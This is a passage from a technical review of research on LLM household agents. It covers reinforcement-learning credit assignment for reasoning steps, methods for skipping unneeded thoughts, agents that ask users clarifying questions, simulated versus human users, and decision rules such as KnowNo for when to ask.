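Researchers can prompt a model to reason at every step or only at some, but prompting doesn't teach it which thoughts were worth writing. Reinforcement learning could teach this, but success or failure is known only at the end of an attempt and doesn't show how any single thought affected the result.

### One reward for a whole attempt

Most of these studies build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for maths problems. The model attempts the same task several times from the same starting state. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

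Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an attempt with a negative one. Limits on the size of each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

If the model plays the tomato game four times and wins once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The win has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each loss has an advantage of −0.58. With three wins and one loss, each win would have an advantage of 0.58 and the loss −1.73, so the rarer outcome has the stronger effect. If all four attempts end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

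*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, all sharing this one number. In the winning tomato game, the walk to the empty countertop gets the same 1.73 as the command that cools the tomato, and so does every thought, including any useless or wrong ones. In a losing game, a good thought at step 2 becomes less likely because of a mistake at step 40. These errors partly cancel out over many games, but more steps per game mean more noise.

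Thoughts are especially exposed to this problem because the environment checks only commands. *RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on simple games and found that they improved early and then often collapsed. In one game, the agents stopped reasoning about the options in varied ways and began repeating stock phrases. *GTR* (2025) reports a similar collapse in an agent that played ALFWorld from images, whose reasoning became illogical and disconnected from its actions. Training the model to imitate reference thoughts alongside the reward prevented this, but the problem could return when the researchers relaxed the imitation later in training.

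### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, adds a second advantage for single steps. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as standing in front of the same closed cabinet. GiGPO groups the actions taken in that state across attempts and compares what followed. It values each action by the later reward, discounted by a factor γ for every step until the reward arrives.

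Suppose four attempts reach the same state and γ is 0.95. One wins four steps later, one wins 20 steps later, and two lose. Their discounted rewards are 0.81, 0.36, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.29. Before any further scaling, the step advantages are 0.52, 0.07, −0.29 and −0.29. The action that led to a quick win therefore gets much more credit than the one that led to a slow win. GiGPO adds this step advantage to the advantage of the whole attempt:

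A = A(attempt) + ω · A(step),

with the weight ω set to 1. The comparison needs no extra games, and it adds about half a second to a training iteration that takes six minutes.

Feng and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld. It succeeded on 31.2% of tasks as a prompted ReAct agent, 77.6% after training with GRPO and 90.8% after training with GiGPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the rates were 12.8%, 72.8% and 86.7%.

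GiGPO can still give credit to the wrong action. In an example from AdaStep, the task is to put a cooled pot on a stove, and four attempts wash the pot at the same sink. Washing doesn't cool it, but one of the four later succeeds anyway. GiGPO gives the washing an advantage of 4.13 in that attempt and −0.74 in the others. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the fixed weight ω with one for each state:

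w(s) = Var[Q(s, a)] / Var(R | s).

Q(s, a) is the average discounted reward after action a in state s, so the weight is the share of the variation in rewards that comes from the choice of action. If the same action sometimes leads to success and sometimes to failure, later events probably explain the difference, and the weight falls. The advantages for washing the pot shrink to 0.86 and −0.56.

On ALFWorld games like those in training, AdaStep scored 97.7% with the 7B model, compared with 92.7% for GiGPO and 80.5% for GRPO. On games outside the training distribution, AdaStep scored 93.3%, GiGPO 89.1% and GRPO 81.0%. HGPO, a rival method, scored 93.2% on these games, so AdaStep's advantage there is mainly over the older methods, GiGPO and GRPO.

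GiGPO's lead over GRPO also depends on the set-up. Feng and colleagues measured a lead of 13 points, and Wang and colleagues measured 8 to 12. The lead was under five points in ALFWorld when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model before reinforcement learning, and in ScienceWorld GiGPO did six points worse than GRPO.

The GRPO, GiGPO and AdaStep agents in the first two studies all write a thought before every command, so comparing their scores shows the value of better credit assignment but not whether the thoughts were needed.

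### CogRouter: choosing a depth of thought

Yang and colleagues' system, CogRouter, lets the agent choose how much to reason at each step. There are four depths:

1. The agent writes a fixed sentence saying that it has finished thinking, and acts.
2. It describes the current state and the available actions, then chooses.
3. It also restates the goal and reviews its recent actions.
4. It also estimates the consequences of each candidate action.

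In the first stage of training, the model learns to write thoughts of all four depths. GPT-4o first solved 500 tasks from each of the two environments without written reasoning. For every step, the researchers then picked a depth at random and had GPT-4o write a thought of that depth leading to the command it had already chosen. Each depth therefore appears in about a quarter of the examples, regardless of how hard the step is.

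The second stage is reinforcement learning in groups of eight attempts. For every step of a successful attempt, the model rewrites its thought at all four depths while the command stays the same. The researchers then measure the model's confidence in the command after each thought, as the average log-probability of the command's n tokens:

Cₖ = (1/n) Σ log P(token | history, thought at depth k).

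They rescale the four values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives zₖ, and turn them into weights:

gₖ = exp(2zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(2zⱼ).

Depth k then receives gₖ times the attempt's advantage. Suppose the agent has just opened the bathroom door, and the confidence values for "go to bathroom" are −0.05, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.30 from the shallowest depth to the deepest. The shallowest depth receives about two-thirds of the advantage and the deepest almost none, so the model becomes more likely to act immediately in such situations.

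The formula does not penalise long thoughts, so the agent saves tokens only where a short thought leaves it at least as confident as a long one would. The rescaling also discards the size of the differences between the four values, so the weights would be the same if the values were a hundred times closer together. On easy steps, tiny differences in confidence may therefore decide which depth the training favours.

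Kim and colleagues found that a thought makes a model more confident in the action it points to, whether that action is right or wrong. CogRouter reduces the risk of misplaced confidence by reweighting only successful attempts. When the researchers also reweighted failed attempts, the model learned to avoid confident mistakes by acting without thought at 83% of steps, and ALFWorld success fell from 92.5% to 83.0%.

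The table gives results for the 7B model on 200 test tasks from each environment. Tokens are the average output per attempt.

| Training | ALFWorld success | Tokens | ScienceWorld success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted ReAct) | 50.5% | 666 | 2.5% | 1,645 |
| Fine-tuning on ReAct-style thoughts | 62.5% | 494 | 19.0% | 661 |
| Fine-tuning on four balanced depths | 57.0% | 3,913 | 35.5% | 3,643 |
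| Balanced depths, then GRPO | 83.5% | 4,995 | 53.0% | 3,740 |
| Balanced depths, then GiGPO | 88.0% | 2,956 | 47.0% | 4,603 |
| Balanced depths, then confidence reweighting | 92.5% | 1,739 | 72.0% | 1,543 |

CogRouter averaged 82.3% over the two environments, 14 points above GRPO, with 62% fewer tokens. Allowing for sampling error in the test tasks, the gain was about 3 to 15 points in ALFWorld and 10 to 28 in ScienceWorld. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gain over GRPO was similar, from 67.3% to 81.0%. Each CogRouter training run took about 1.4 times as long as a GRPO run, but CogRouter passed 90% in ALFWorld within the first 100 of its 150 iterations, which took about as long as the whole GRPO run.

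All three reinforcement-learning agents began with a balanced mix of reasoning depths. The agents trained with the standard methods, GRPO and GiGPO, ended up using the deepest level at about 77% of ALFWorld steps. Deep thoughts were common in successful attempts, so training rewarded them even at steps that didn't need them. The CogRouter agent used the deepest level at 12% of steps and the shallowest at 55%.

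In ScienceWorld, CogRouter's agent planned most at the start of a task. It used its deepest level of reasoning at 22% of first steps and 7% of later ones, and by the end it acted without reasoning 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues also report that the agent reasoned deeply more often on long tasks (22% of steps) than on short ones (8%). However, the four percentages they give for short tasks are identical to those for all tasks. Both sets can't be right if long tasks differ so much, so the size of this trend is uncertain.

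### RACE: deleting thoughts that later actions don't need

CogRouter judges each thought by its effect on the next command, but a thought such as "fridge first, microwave after that" can guide several commands. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long a thought's influence lasts. They took successful attempts by Qwen3.5-9B in ScienceWorld and an online-shopping simulator and deleted every thought after a certain step, leaving the commands and observations in place. At each later step, they had the model choose a command four times and counted how often it matched the original.

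Some thoughts supported only the next command, while others were enough for the model to reproduce several. The match rate closely followed a quantity that is cheaper to compute, the fall in the log-likelihood of the original command. Their training method, RACE, uses this fall to decide which thoughts to delete:

1. Record the average log-likelihood per token of every command, with all thoughts in place.
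2. Keep the first thought. Delete the second and recompute the value for the current command and every later one.
3. If no value falls by more than 0.001, which is about 0.1% in probability per token, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise, restore the thought.
4. Go on to the next thought, with the earlier deletions still in effect.

Small losses can add up because each comparison starts from the already shortened record, but over 30 steps they could lower a command's probability per token by only about 3%. The test is also strict because it protects the original command even where a different one would have worked as well.

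The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on successful attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the unneeded thoughts deleted. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, applying the same test for unneeded thoughts to its own successful attempts. Thoughts that could be deleted got no credit from the reward, and the researchers used a second training signal to teach the model to end its reasoning immediately at those steps.

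Cheng and colleagues tested the agents on all 1,819 ScienceWorld test tasks. "Sparse ReAct" is a prompt that lets the untrained model skip thoughts. AdaptThink is a training method that adds a small reward for every step without a thought.

| Agent (Qwen3.5-9B) | Success | Reasoning tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted ReAct | 18.5% | 2,210 |
| Sparse ReAct | 19.9% | 2,126 |
| AdaptThink | 64.5% | 1,252 |
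| RACE, fine-tuning only | 43.1% | 1,966 |
| RACE, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 1,403 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 74.6% | 2,073 |
| RACE fine-tuning, then ordinary GRPO | 75.5% | 2,573 |

Without training, letting the model skip thoughts made almost no difference. Sparse ReAct used 4% fewer tokens, and its 1.3-point gain in success is within sampling error. The large gains in success came from training in general. RACE added a 32% reduction in reasoning tokens compared with ordinary training, while its success rate was 1.3 points lower, a difference that could also be chance. AdaptThink used even fewer tokens but scored nine points lower than RACE, probably because it gives the same bonus for skipping a useful thought as for skipping a useless one.

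The last row also supports Yang and colleagues' finding that ordinary training encourages more reasoning. Although the model began with shortened records, its reasoning grew from 1,966 to 2,573 tokens per attempt under GRPO.

After reinforcement learning, RACE's agent skipped the thought at 70% of ScienceWorld steps, up from 37% after fine-tuning. The thoughts it wrote doubled in length, from 132 to 273 tokens. In one task, it had to make violet paint. It first reasoned that it should combine red and blue, then tried to pick up the red paint, but the simulator rejected the action because the paint is a liquid. The agent reasoned again and decided to pour the red paint into a cup. It then poured in the blue, mixed them and registered the result without reasoning again.

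When the agent answered questions by searching for documents, it skipped only 6% of thoughts. This may be because each search result contains new facts to interpret, while pouring the blue paint after the red requires no new decision.

RACE's agent may be able to skip so many thoughts because it can draw on earlier ones, but that can't explain how CogRouter's agent reasons less. The CogRouter prompt that Yang and colleagues print lists past observations and commands but not past thoughts. When their agent skips a thought, it has only the task and that list to work from, as an act-only agent does.

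### Agents trained with and without thoughts

CogRouter and RACE are good evidence that a trained agent doesn't need to reason at every step in these environments. They are weaker evidence about whether it needs to reason at all, because neither study included an agent trained without reasoning.

The nearest case is a variant of CogRouter that measured confidence by the least likely token in a command instead of the average. It learned to act without reasoning at 92.7% of ALFWorld steps. Games were limited to 30 commands, so it reasoned about twice per game at most. It won 81.5% of games using 1,228 tokens per game, while the GRPO agent, which usually thought at the deepest level, won 83.5% using 4,995. The two-point difference is well within sampling error. However, the two agents were trained differently, and the variant's few remaining thoughts may have come at the steps where they mattered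 most.

The two fine-tuned agents in Yang and colleagues' study are more closely matched, because both learned from attempts at 500 tasks per environment. Training on the four reasoning depths instead of ReAct-style thoughts raised success in ScienceWorld from 19.0% to 35.5%. In ALFWorld it lowered success from 62.5% to 57.0%, which could be due to chance. More elaborate reasoning helped in ScienceWorld, where the inferences are harder, although both agents were trained on some reasoning.

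*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) compared matched agents with and without thoughts in a small grid world without language. The thoughts were two special symbols that an agent could output to change its context but not the world. The researchers expected these symbols to activate skills from earlier training. The pretrained agent learned much faster when it could use the symbols than when they were blocked. Agents without pretraining learned nothing in either case. This fits the idea that thoughts help by drawing on knowledge a model already has, although a single symbol is much simpler than a paragraph of written reasoning.

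*TimeWarp* (2026) fine-tunes web agents on different versions of the same recorded attempts, after a program has removed different parts of the responses. One version keeps only the actions. A household experiment could copy this design and add the same amount of reinforcement learning to each version, which would show how much a household agent gains from thoughts over its whole training.

### When the agent has practised in the same environment

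CogRouter trained agents on 2,420 ALFWorld tasks and 2,120 ScienceWorld tasks, then tested them in the same two environments. RACE also used separate training and test tasks from each simulator. New rooms and objects prevent the agent from memorising a whole solution, but the commands and types of task stay the same. An agent that has washed hundreds of objects may no longer need to work out that washing requires a sink. Practice may have made its reasoning unnecessary, in which case reasoning would still be useful to an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen.

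*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) suggests that lessons from earlier attempts can help an agent more than reasoning at each step. In ALFWorld, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.7% without thinking and 71.3% with it. A coding agent then wrote rules based on earlier attempts and added them to the prompt. With these rules and no thinking, the model scored 83.3% and used about a fifth of the tokens. Rules from attempts without thinking worked about as well as rules from attempts with it. The rules were specific to ALFWorld, so they may not help in other environments.

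Both methods also evaluate individual thoughts only in successful attempts. Failed attempts affect training only through the reward for the whole attempt, so neither method tests whether adding a thought would have led to success. RACE's limit of 30 steps per attempt also excludes many long experiments. In Yang and colleagues' third group of ScienceWorld tasks, where reminders and revised plans should matter most, expert solutions average 94 steps.

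The right amount of reasoning in one environment may not carry over to another. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* tested rules that cut thoughts short without training any weights. It compared them at savings of 20–50% in ALFWorld and 50–80% in ScienceWorld, because the two environments need different amounts of thinking per step. A direct test would train an agent to skip thoughts in ALFWorld and then test it in ScienceWorld without further training.

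Neither text world includes precise movement. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus on embodied tasks with their thinking modes turned on. Perception and planning improved, but success fell on tasks that required precise action, such as alignment and navigation. Unneeded reasoning mostly wastes tokens in ALFWorld, but it may make fine movements worse.

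## Experiments in which the agent can ask a user

An agent that is only thinking has to work with what it has already read or learned in training, but asking a user can give it new information. This makes questions harder to evaluate than thoughts. If an agent that asks questions does better than one that doesn't, it may have handled the conversation well, or it may just have had more information.

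### Asking where things are

In *Asking Before Acting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added questions to ALFWorld by changing the examples in the prompt. They played training games themselves and typed a question wherever they lacked information. Before each question they wrote a thought explaining why they were asking, such as "But where is the mug? Let me ask that person." Each prompt contained two of these games. The baselines were ReAct and BUTLER, which Shridhar and colleagues trained by imitation.

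During the tests, a small language model, Vicuna-7B, played the user. Its prompt listed the location of every object in the room, taken from the simulator. Even so, it answered only 72.5% of 40 test questions correctly. In one printed exchange, a dish sponge is listed on a dining table, but Vicuna replied with a garbage can and two drawers. That reply appears word for word in a solved example in the prompt, so the model may have copied it.

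GPT-3.5 won 65% of unseen games with ReAct and 85% when it could ask questions, compared with 37% for BUTLER's best run. When Vicuna-7B also played the agent, it rarely won with ReAct, and asking questions raised its success rate by more than 40 percentage points, to 48%. Wrong answers often did little damage because a room can contain several objects of the same kind. In one game, the simulated user said that spray bottle 3 was on the countertop, and the agent found spray bottle 1 there and used it instead.

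Asking questions also shortened the games, cutting GPT-3.5's average from 13.1 commands to 6.3. Its successful games averaged 11.5 outputs of all kinds, so about five per game were thoughts or questions if both averages cover the same games. Chen and colleagues print two ordinary games with questions, and the agent asks one in each. In one game, all the mugs are on the dining table. The ReAct agent repeatedly searches the drawers, side tables and bed but never goes there, while the other agent asks where the mug is and finishes in four commands.

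The ReAct agent had no access to the list of locations, so the 20-point gain for GPT-3.5 combines the effect of asking with the effect of knowing where things are.

### ReSpAct with and without the user's information

Dongre and colleagues tried to separate these effects in their tests of ReSpAct. They ran GPT-4o on the 134 unseen games with six prompts per task type. The ReAct prompts used the same solved games as the ReSpAct prompts, but without the messages to the user. The simulated user had a correct list of steps for the game, such as which dresser held the newspaper and which lamp to use, and was told to answer only what the agent asked.

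In another test, the ReAct agent received likely locations for the objects it needed, but still couldn't ask questions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Agent | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, best of six | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 79.4 | 80.6 | 50.0 |
| ReAct with likely locations | 83.6 | 84.3 | – |
| ReSpAct (can ask) | 85.3 | 87.3 | 67.2 |

Letting GPT-4o ask questions raised its average by 5.9 points. Location information alone raised it by 4.2 points, so most of the gain did not require a conversation. The remaining 1.7 points are too few to distinguish from chance, because the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Averaging six runs reduces this error to 1.8 points at best, and the reduction is smaller if the same games are hard under every prompt.

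It is also uncertain exactly how much of the gain comes from asking questions rather than from having more information. Weighted by the number of games, the scores for the six task types average 80.3% for ReAct, 82.7% for the agent given locations and 85.3% for the agent that can ask questions. On these figures, about half the gain over ReAct remains after controlling for information. However, two of the best scores for the agent given locations don't correspond to whole numbers of games. For example, 92.0% of 31 cleaning games would be 28.5 wins. This agent may have played a different set of games from the others.

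The control did not give the agents equal information, either. The simulated user knew every step of the solution and could help after a failed command, whereas the ReAct agent learned only where objects were likely to be. Some of the remaining 1.7 points could therefore come from this difference in information.

Llama gained much more, 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 29. The researchers label its scores as averages over six prompts, but the results for every task type match whole numbers of wins in a single run, with 67 games won without questions and 90 with them. The researchers did not test Llama with location information. Llama may have gained more because a weaker model benefits more from conversation, or because it is worse at searching and benefits more from being told where to look.

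Dongre and colleagues also tested the method on conversations about travel bookings. The success score rose by about three points for both GPT-4o-mini and Llama, but with 100 conversations, gains this small could be due to chance.

### When the user is vague or wrong

The results above depend on a user who gives exact, correct answers. Dongre and colleagues tried a simulated user who named a kind of furniture but not which piece, for example "the dresser" instead of "dresser 1". Success fell to 52.9%, and to 32.1% with a user who suggested places at random.

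An agent with nobody to ask succeeded 79.4% of the time, so access to a vague user made the agent much worse, even though a vague answer still contains some information and the agent could have ignored it and searched as usual. The exemplars may be partly responsible. In the one printed in full, the user answers both questions precisely, so the model has no example of how to handle a poor answer.

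Even a well-informed user did not help an agent that handled the conversation badly. The ReSpAct variant with dense thoughts and feedback often conversed needlessly, and had a success rate of 48.5% in its best run.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure in a version of ALFWorld in which only one particular object counts. The agent asks which spatula the user prefers. The simulated user has this information but replies that it depends on personal preference, then asks the agent to describe the spatulas. The agent only repeats its question, and the two never get any further. In another game, the agent learns that the eggs are in the garbage can, assumes that it can't use them, and asks for the nearest grocery store. The game would have accepted those eggs, but the simulated user couldn't correct the agent's assumption.

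### Simulated users compared with people

In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 88.8% of the time with a human expert as the user and 85.3% with a simulated user, a difference within sampling error. The choice of user mattered far more in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that meets a list of requirements. On 100 requests, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 8% of the time without asking questions, 12% with a simulated user and 50% with human users.

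The 38-point difference between simulated and human users is far too large to be chance. The simulated user's prompt probably explains much of it, because it required the user to choose a listed product even if none was suitable. In the prompt's example, the user wants a noise-cancelling USB microphone, the search returns a headset, earbuds and a car stereo adapter, and the user replies, "Let's proceed with the first one then." A person could tell the agent to search again. People may also have done some of the agent's work by suggesting better searches, so the 50% does not measure the agent's ability alone.

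In customer service, simulated users tend to make agents look better than they are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The typical difference was smaller, but the agent still succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models simulating users than with people.

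Differences in the conversations may explain this. The simulated users tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, while people waited for the agent to ask. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated users were more likely to suggest another approach.

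If a simulated user volunteers everything, the agent has little left to ask. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models wrote questions about a person's goals, and DeepSeek answered in the person's place. Its answers commonly listed every goal, so even a poorly chosen question could reveal the whole task.

Tests with simulated users can also underestimate an agent's success with people on some tasks in a benchmark and overestimate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries work through 18 shopping tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the first difference is expected, because an agent that succeeds 20% of the time still fails five runs in a row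 about a third of the time. This can't explain why the agent did worse with people on the easier tasks.

The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. This 8.9-point gain is larger than GPT-4o's total gain from asking questions in ALFWorld.

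A simulated user who makes the agent fail more often is not necessarily more realistic. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants appear to perform substantially worse with simulated users trained on real conversations. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success with four models specialised in imitating users or human behaviour, but attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions. One of these models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

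Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other settings. The most obvious difference in household experiments is that the simulated users in ALFWorld could look up the location of every object, while a real user may not know which cabinet the mug is in. The ReSpAct results therefore show what an agent can do with an unusually well-informed user.

### Questions that save search and questions that settle the goal

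Experiments often count two kinds of question as clarification. An agent can ask where the tomato is, which saves it a search, or which tomato the user wants, which settles what the task is.

| What the agent asks about | Example | Can it find out without asking? | Can the answer raise the ordinary ALFWorld score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Where is the mug? | Yes, by searching | Yes |
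| What to do after a failure | Cabinet 2 won't open. Where else could I look? | Often, by trying something else | Yes |
| Which object | I found two CDs. Which one should I take? | Usually not | No, any CD counts |
| What the user prefers | Where should the yogurt go? | Usually not | No, the task already gives the destination |

An agent can ask a question to avoid searching for an object ("Where is the yogurt?") or to find out what the user wants done with it ("Where should the yogurt go?"), and the wording alone doesn't show which kind of question it is.

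ALFWorld's scoring does not measure whether an agent follows the user's preferences. In one game printed in the ReSpAct paper, the agent finds four tissue boxes, asks which two to move, and learns that the user wants numbers 2 and 4. Moving any two would have completed the task. The higher success rates in ordinary ALFWorld are therefore evidence that asking questions helps an agent find objects and recover from failures, but not that it helps the agent do what a particular person wants.

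Dongre and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the agent's messages into categories, and people checked the results. About half of the messages stated an assumption for the user to confirm or correct, such as a list of places where a mug was likely to be. Successful games averaged 1.3 exchanges with the user for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Llama. When they restricted messages to a fixed set of types, requests for an object's location were among the most common.

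To test whether an agent can ask about the goal, a task must leave part of the goal unspecified. *ZeroHero* omits details such as the destination. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains an agent to find out which object a user means in as few questions as possible, for example by asking whether the cup is red and then whether it is on the kitchen counter.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a simulated robot arm that had to put the right red block into a bowl. With three, four and five red blocks on the table, the ReAct agent succeeded in 65%, 70% and 55% of attempts, and the agent that could ask the user succeeded in 85%, 85% and 90%. Each rate comes from only 20 attempts. The ReAct agent could succeed by trial and error because the task ended when the right block was in the bowl. If the task didn't end, the agent removed the block and tried another.

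This strategy failed when there were more combinations to try. In another task, each base on the table had a matching colour that the agent did not know. With two bases there are two possible matchings, and the ReAct agent succeeded 95% of the time. With four bases there are 24, and it succeeded 5% of the time. The agent that could ask succeeded 100% of the time with two bases and 90% with four, although it could ask about only three of the four bases and had to infer the last colour.

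In a real home, an agent learns that it has brought the wrong cup only if someone tells it. Tasks that end automatically on success therefore make an agent that never asks look more capable than it would be in a home.

### What people ask, and what they can answer

In *Task Matters*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how people ask and answer questions about a task. They observed 14 pairs of people organising a refrigerator and then mixing cocktails. One person in each pair knew how the tasks should be done, and the other could find out only by asking.

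For the refrigerator, most questions were about where things should go and what the other person preferred. In nine of the 14 sessions, the learner began with preferences and then turned to other matters. For the cocktails, learners asked mainly about ingredients, amounts and the order of steps, and in ten sessions they asked about preferences throughout. An agent that asks all its questions at the start might therefore suit the first task better than the second. The instructions told learners to follow the other person's habits and preferences, so we can't tell from the study how often people would ask about them unprompted.

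In a block-building task, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people's questions were mostly about missing details of the goal, such as the colour or orientation of a block, and seldom about ambiguous wording. Language models sometimes asked similar questions. People also checked their work as they went by asking questions such as "like that?", but the models never did. Users can answer such a question easily because they can look at the result instead of having to describe it in advance.

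*AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, groups the tasks by whether the missing information concerns human preference, common sense or safety. An agent may be able to settle a matter of common sense without asking the user, but it can't work out a stranger's preferences the same way.

The choice of question also affects how easily a person can answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, designed questions for a service robot that has to identify one of several similar objects. If C is the set of candidates, the value of asking about a feature a, such as colour, is

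IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a),

where H(C) is the uncertainty before the answer and H(C | a) is the average uncertainty after it. With four equally likely books, the uncertainty is two bits. If two are red and two are blue, asking about colour removes one bit. If all four have different titles, asking for the title removes both.

A person may remember the colour of a book but not its title. The researchers therefore had 1,200 people look at pictures of objects, close the pictures, and rank the objects' features by how memorable and useful they were. The robot uses this ranking only to choose between features with equal information gain, so in the example it would still ask for the title, which has the higher gain.

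The method identified the target 88.5% of the time on a dataset of 120 scenes. Crowd workers answered only the first question about each scene, and the researchers left out objects that the vision model had failed to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform in a full conversation with a robot in someone's home. *Take That for Me* (2025) comes closer to that setting, with a Toyota robot in a mock home and a user who points at the object. Pointing can narrow down the candidates before the robot asks anything, but an agent that receives only text can't use it.

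## Deciding when a question is worth asking

Each question interrupts the user. Under decision theory, an agent should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption. This expected benefit is called the value of information.

### A choice between two cups

Suppose a user asks a robot for "the cup", and the robot finds a red one and a blue one. It estimates a 60% probability that the user wants the red one. Bringing the wrong cup delays the user by 60 seconds, because the robot has to go back for the other. Asking takes 15 seconds.

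If the robot doesn't ask, it should bring the red cup, and the user will lose 0.4 × 60 = 24 seconds to mistakes on average. If it asks and the user answers correctly, the user loses only the 15 seconds the question takes. Asking therefore saves nine seconds on average.

More generally, let p be the probability that the likelier cup is the right one, W the cost of bringing the wrong cup and c the cost of a question. Asking pays when

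(1 − p)W > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/W.

With these values, the robot should ask only if it is less than 75% sure (1 − 15/60). A robot that is 80% sure should bring the cup without asking, even though it will be wrong one time in five.

The more trouble a mistake would cause, the surer a robot should be before it acts without asking. For example, a robot might have to choose between a plastic and a metal bowl to put in the microwave. If the metal one would cause an hour of trouble, a 15-second question is worth asking unless the robot is already at least 99.6% sure of its choice.

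The user can also be wrong. If the user's answer is correct with probability r, asking is worthwhile when (r − p)W > c. For a user who is right 90% of the time, the confidence below which the agent should ask about the cups falls from 75% to 65%. Chen and colleagues used a language model to play the user, and it was right 72.5% of the time. With a user like that, asking at 60% confidence would add 31.5 seconds on average, compared with 24 for guessing.

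Terashima and colleagues use information gain to choose between questions, but it leaves out these costs. Asking which cup the user wants removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty whether a mistake wastes a minute or an hour. An agent can therefore use information gain to rank questions, but it also needs the costs to decide whether to ask at all.

The rule also depends on an accurate p. A robot that reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will skip questions it should ask.

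### KnowNo: a threshold with a guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with inaccurate confidence by first measuring how much confidence a language model gives to correct actions. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and the user's instruction, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
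2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option. Using letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which have lower probabilities just because they contain more tokens.
3. Before the robot starts work, the researchers collect N example scenarios and label the correct option in each. They score each example as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. For an acceptable failure rate ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is q̂.
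4. In a new scene, the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The method in steps 3 and 4 is called conformal prediction. With 400 examples and an ε of 15%, q̂ is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If two cups had confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, the program would keep both, so the robot would ask. If they had confidences of 0.85 and 0.15, the program would keep only the first, and the robot would bring it.

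If the new scene comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. It therefore exceeds q̂ with probability at most ε, so the correct option is kept with probability at least 1 − ε. An unlucky set of examples could still give a bad threshold, so Ren and colleagues calibrate more strictly to make the guarantee hold with 99% probability. With 400 examples, this means aiming for a failure rate of roughly 11% to be 99% sure that the actual rate stays below 15%.

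The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. With a worse model, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased against options A and B, it needed help in 86% of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. But the guarantee assumes that new scenes resemble the examples, that the person answers correctly, that the text describes the relevant objects and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. It is also an average over scenes, so a robot that meets its target overall may still fail often on one kind of request.

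For tasks with several steps, the researchers score each example by the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step, and they apply a single threshold throughout the task. If the lowest confidence meets the threshold, the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. Calibrating each step separately would give a weaker guarantee, because small failure rates add up over a long task.

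Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with "Simple Set", which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a target. They tuned that target in simulation so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often.

| Robot and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
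|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting arm, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting arm, no help | 41% | 38% | – |
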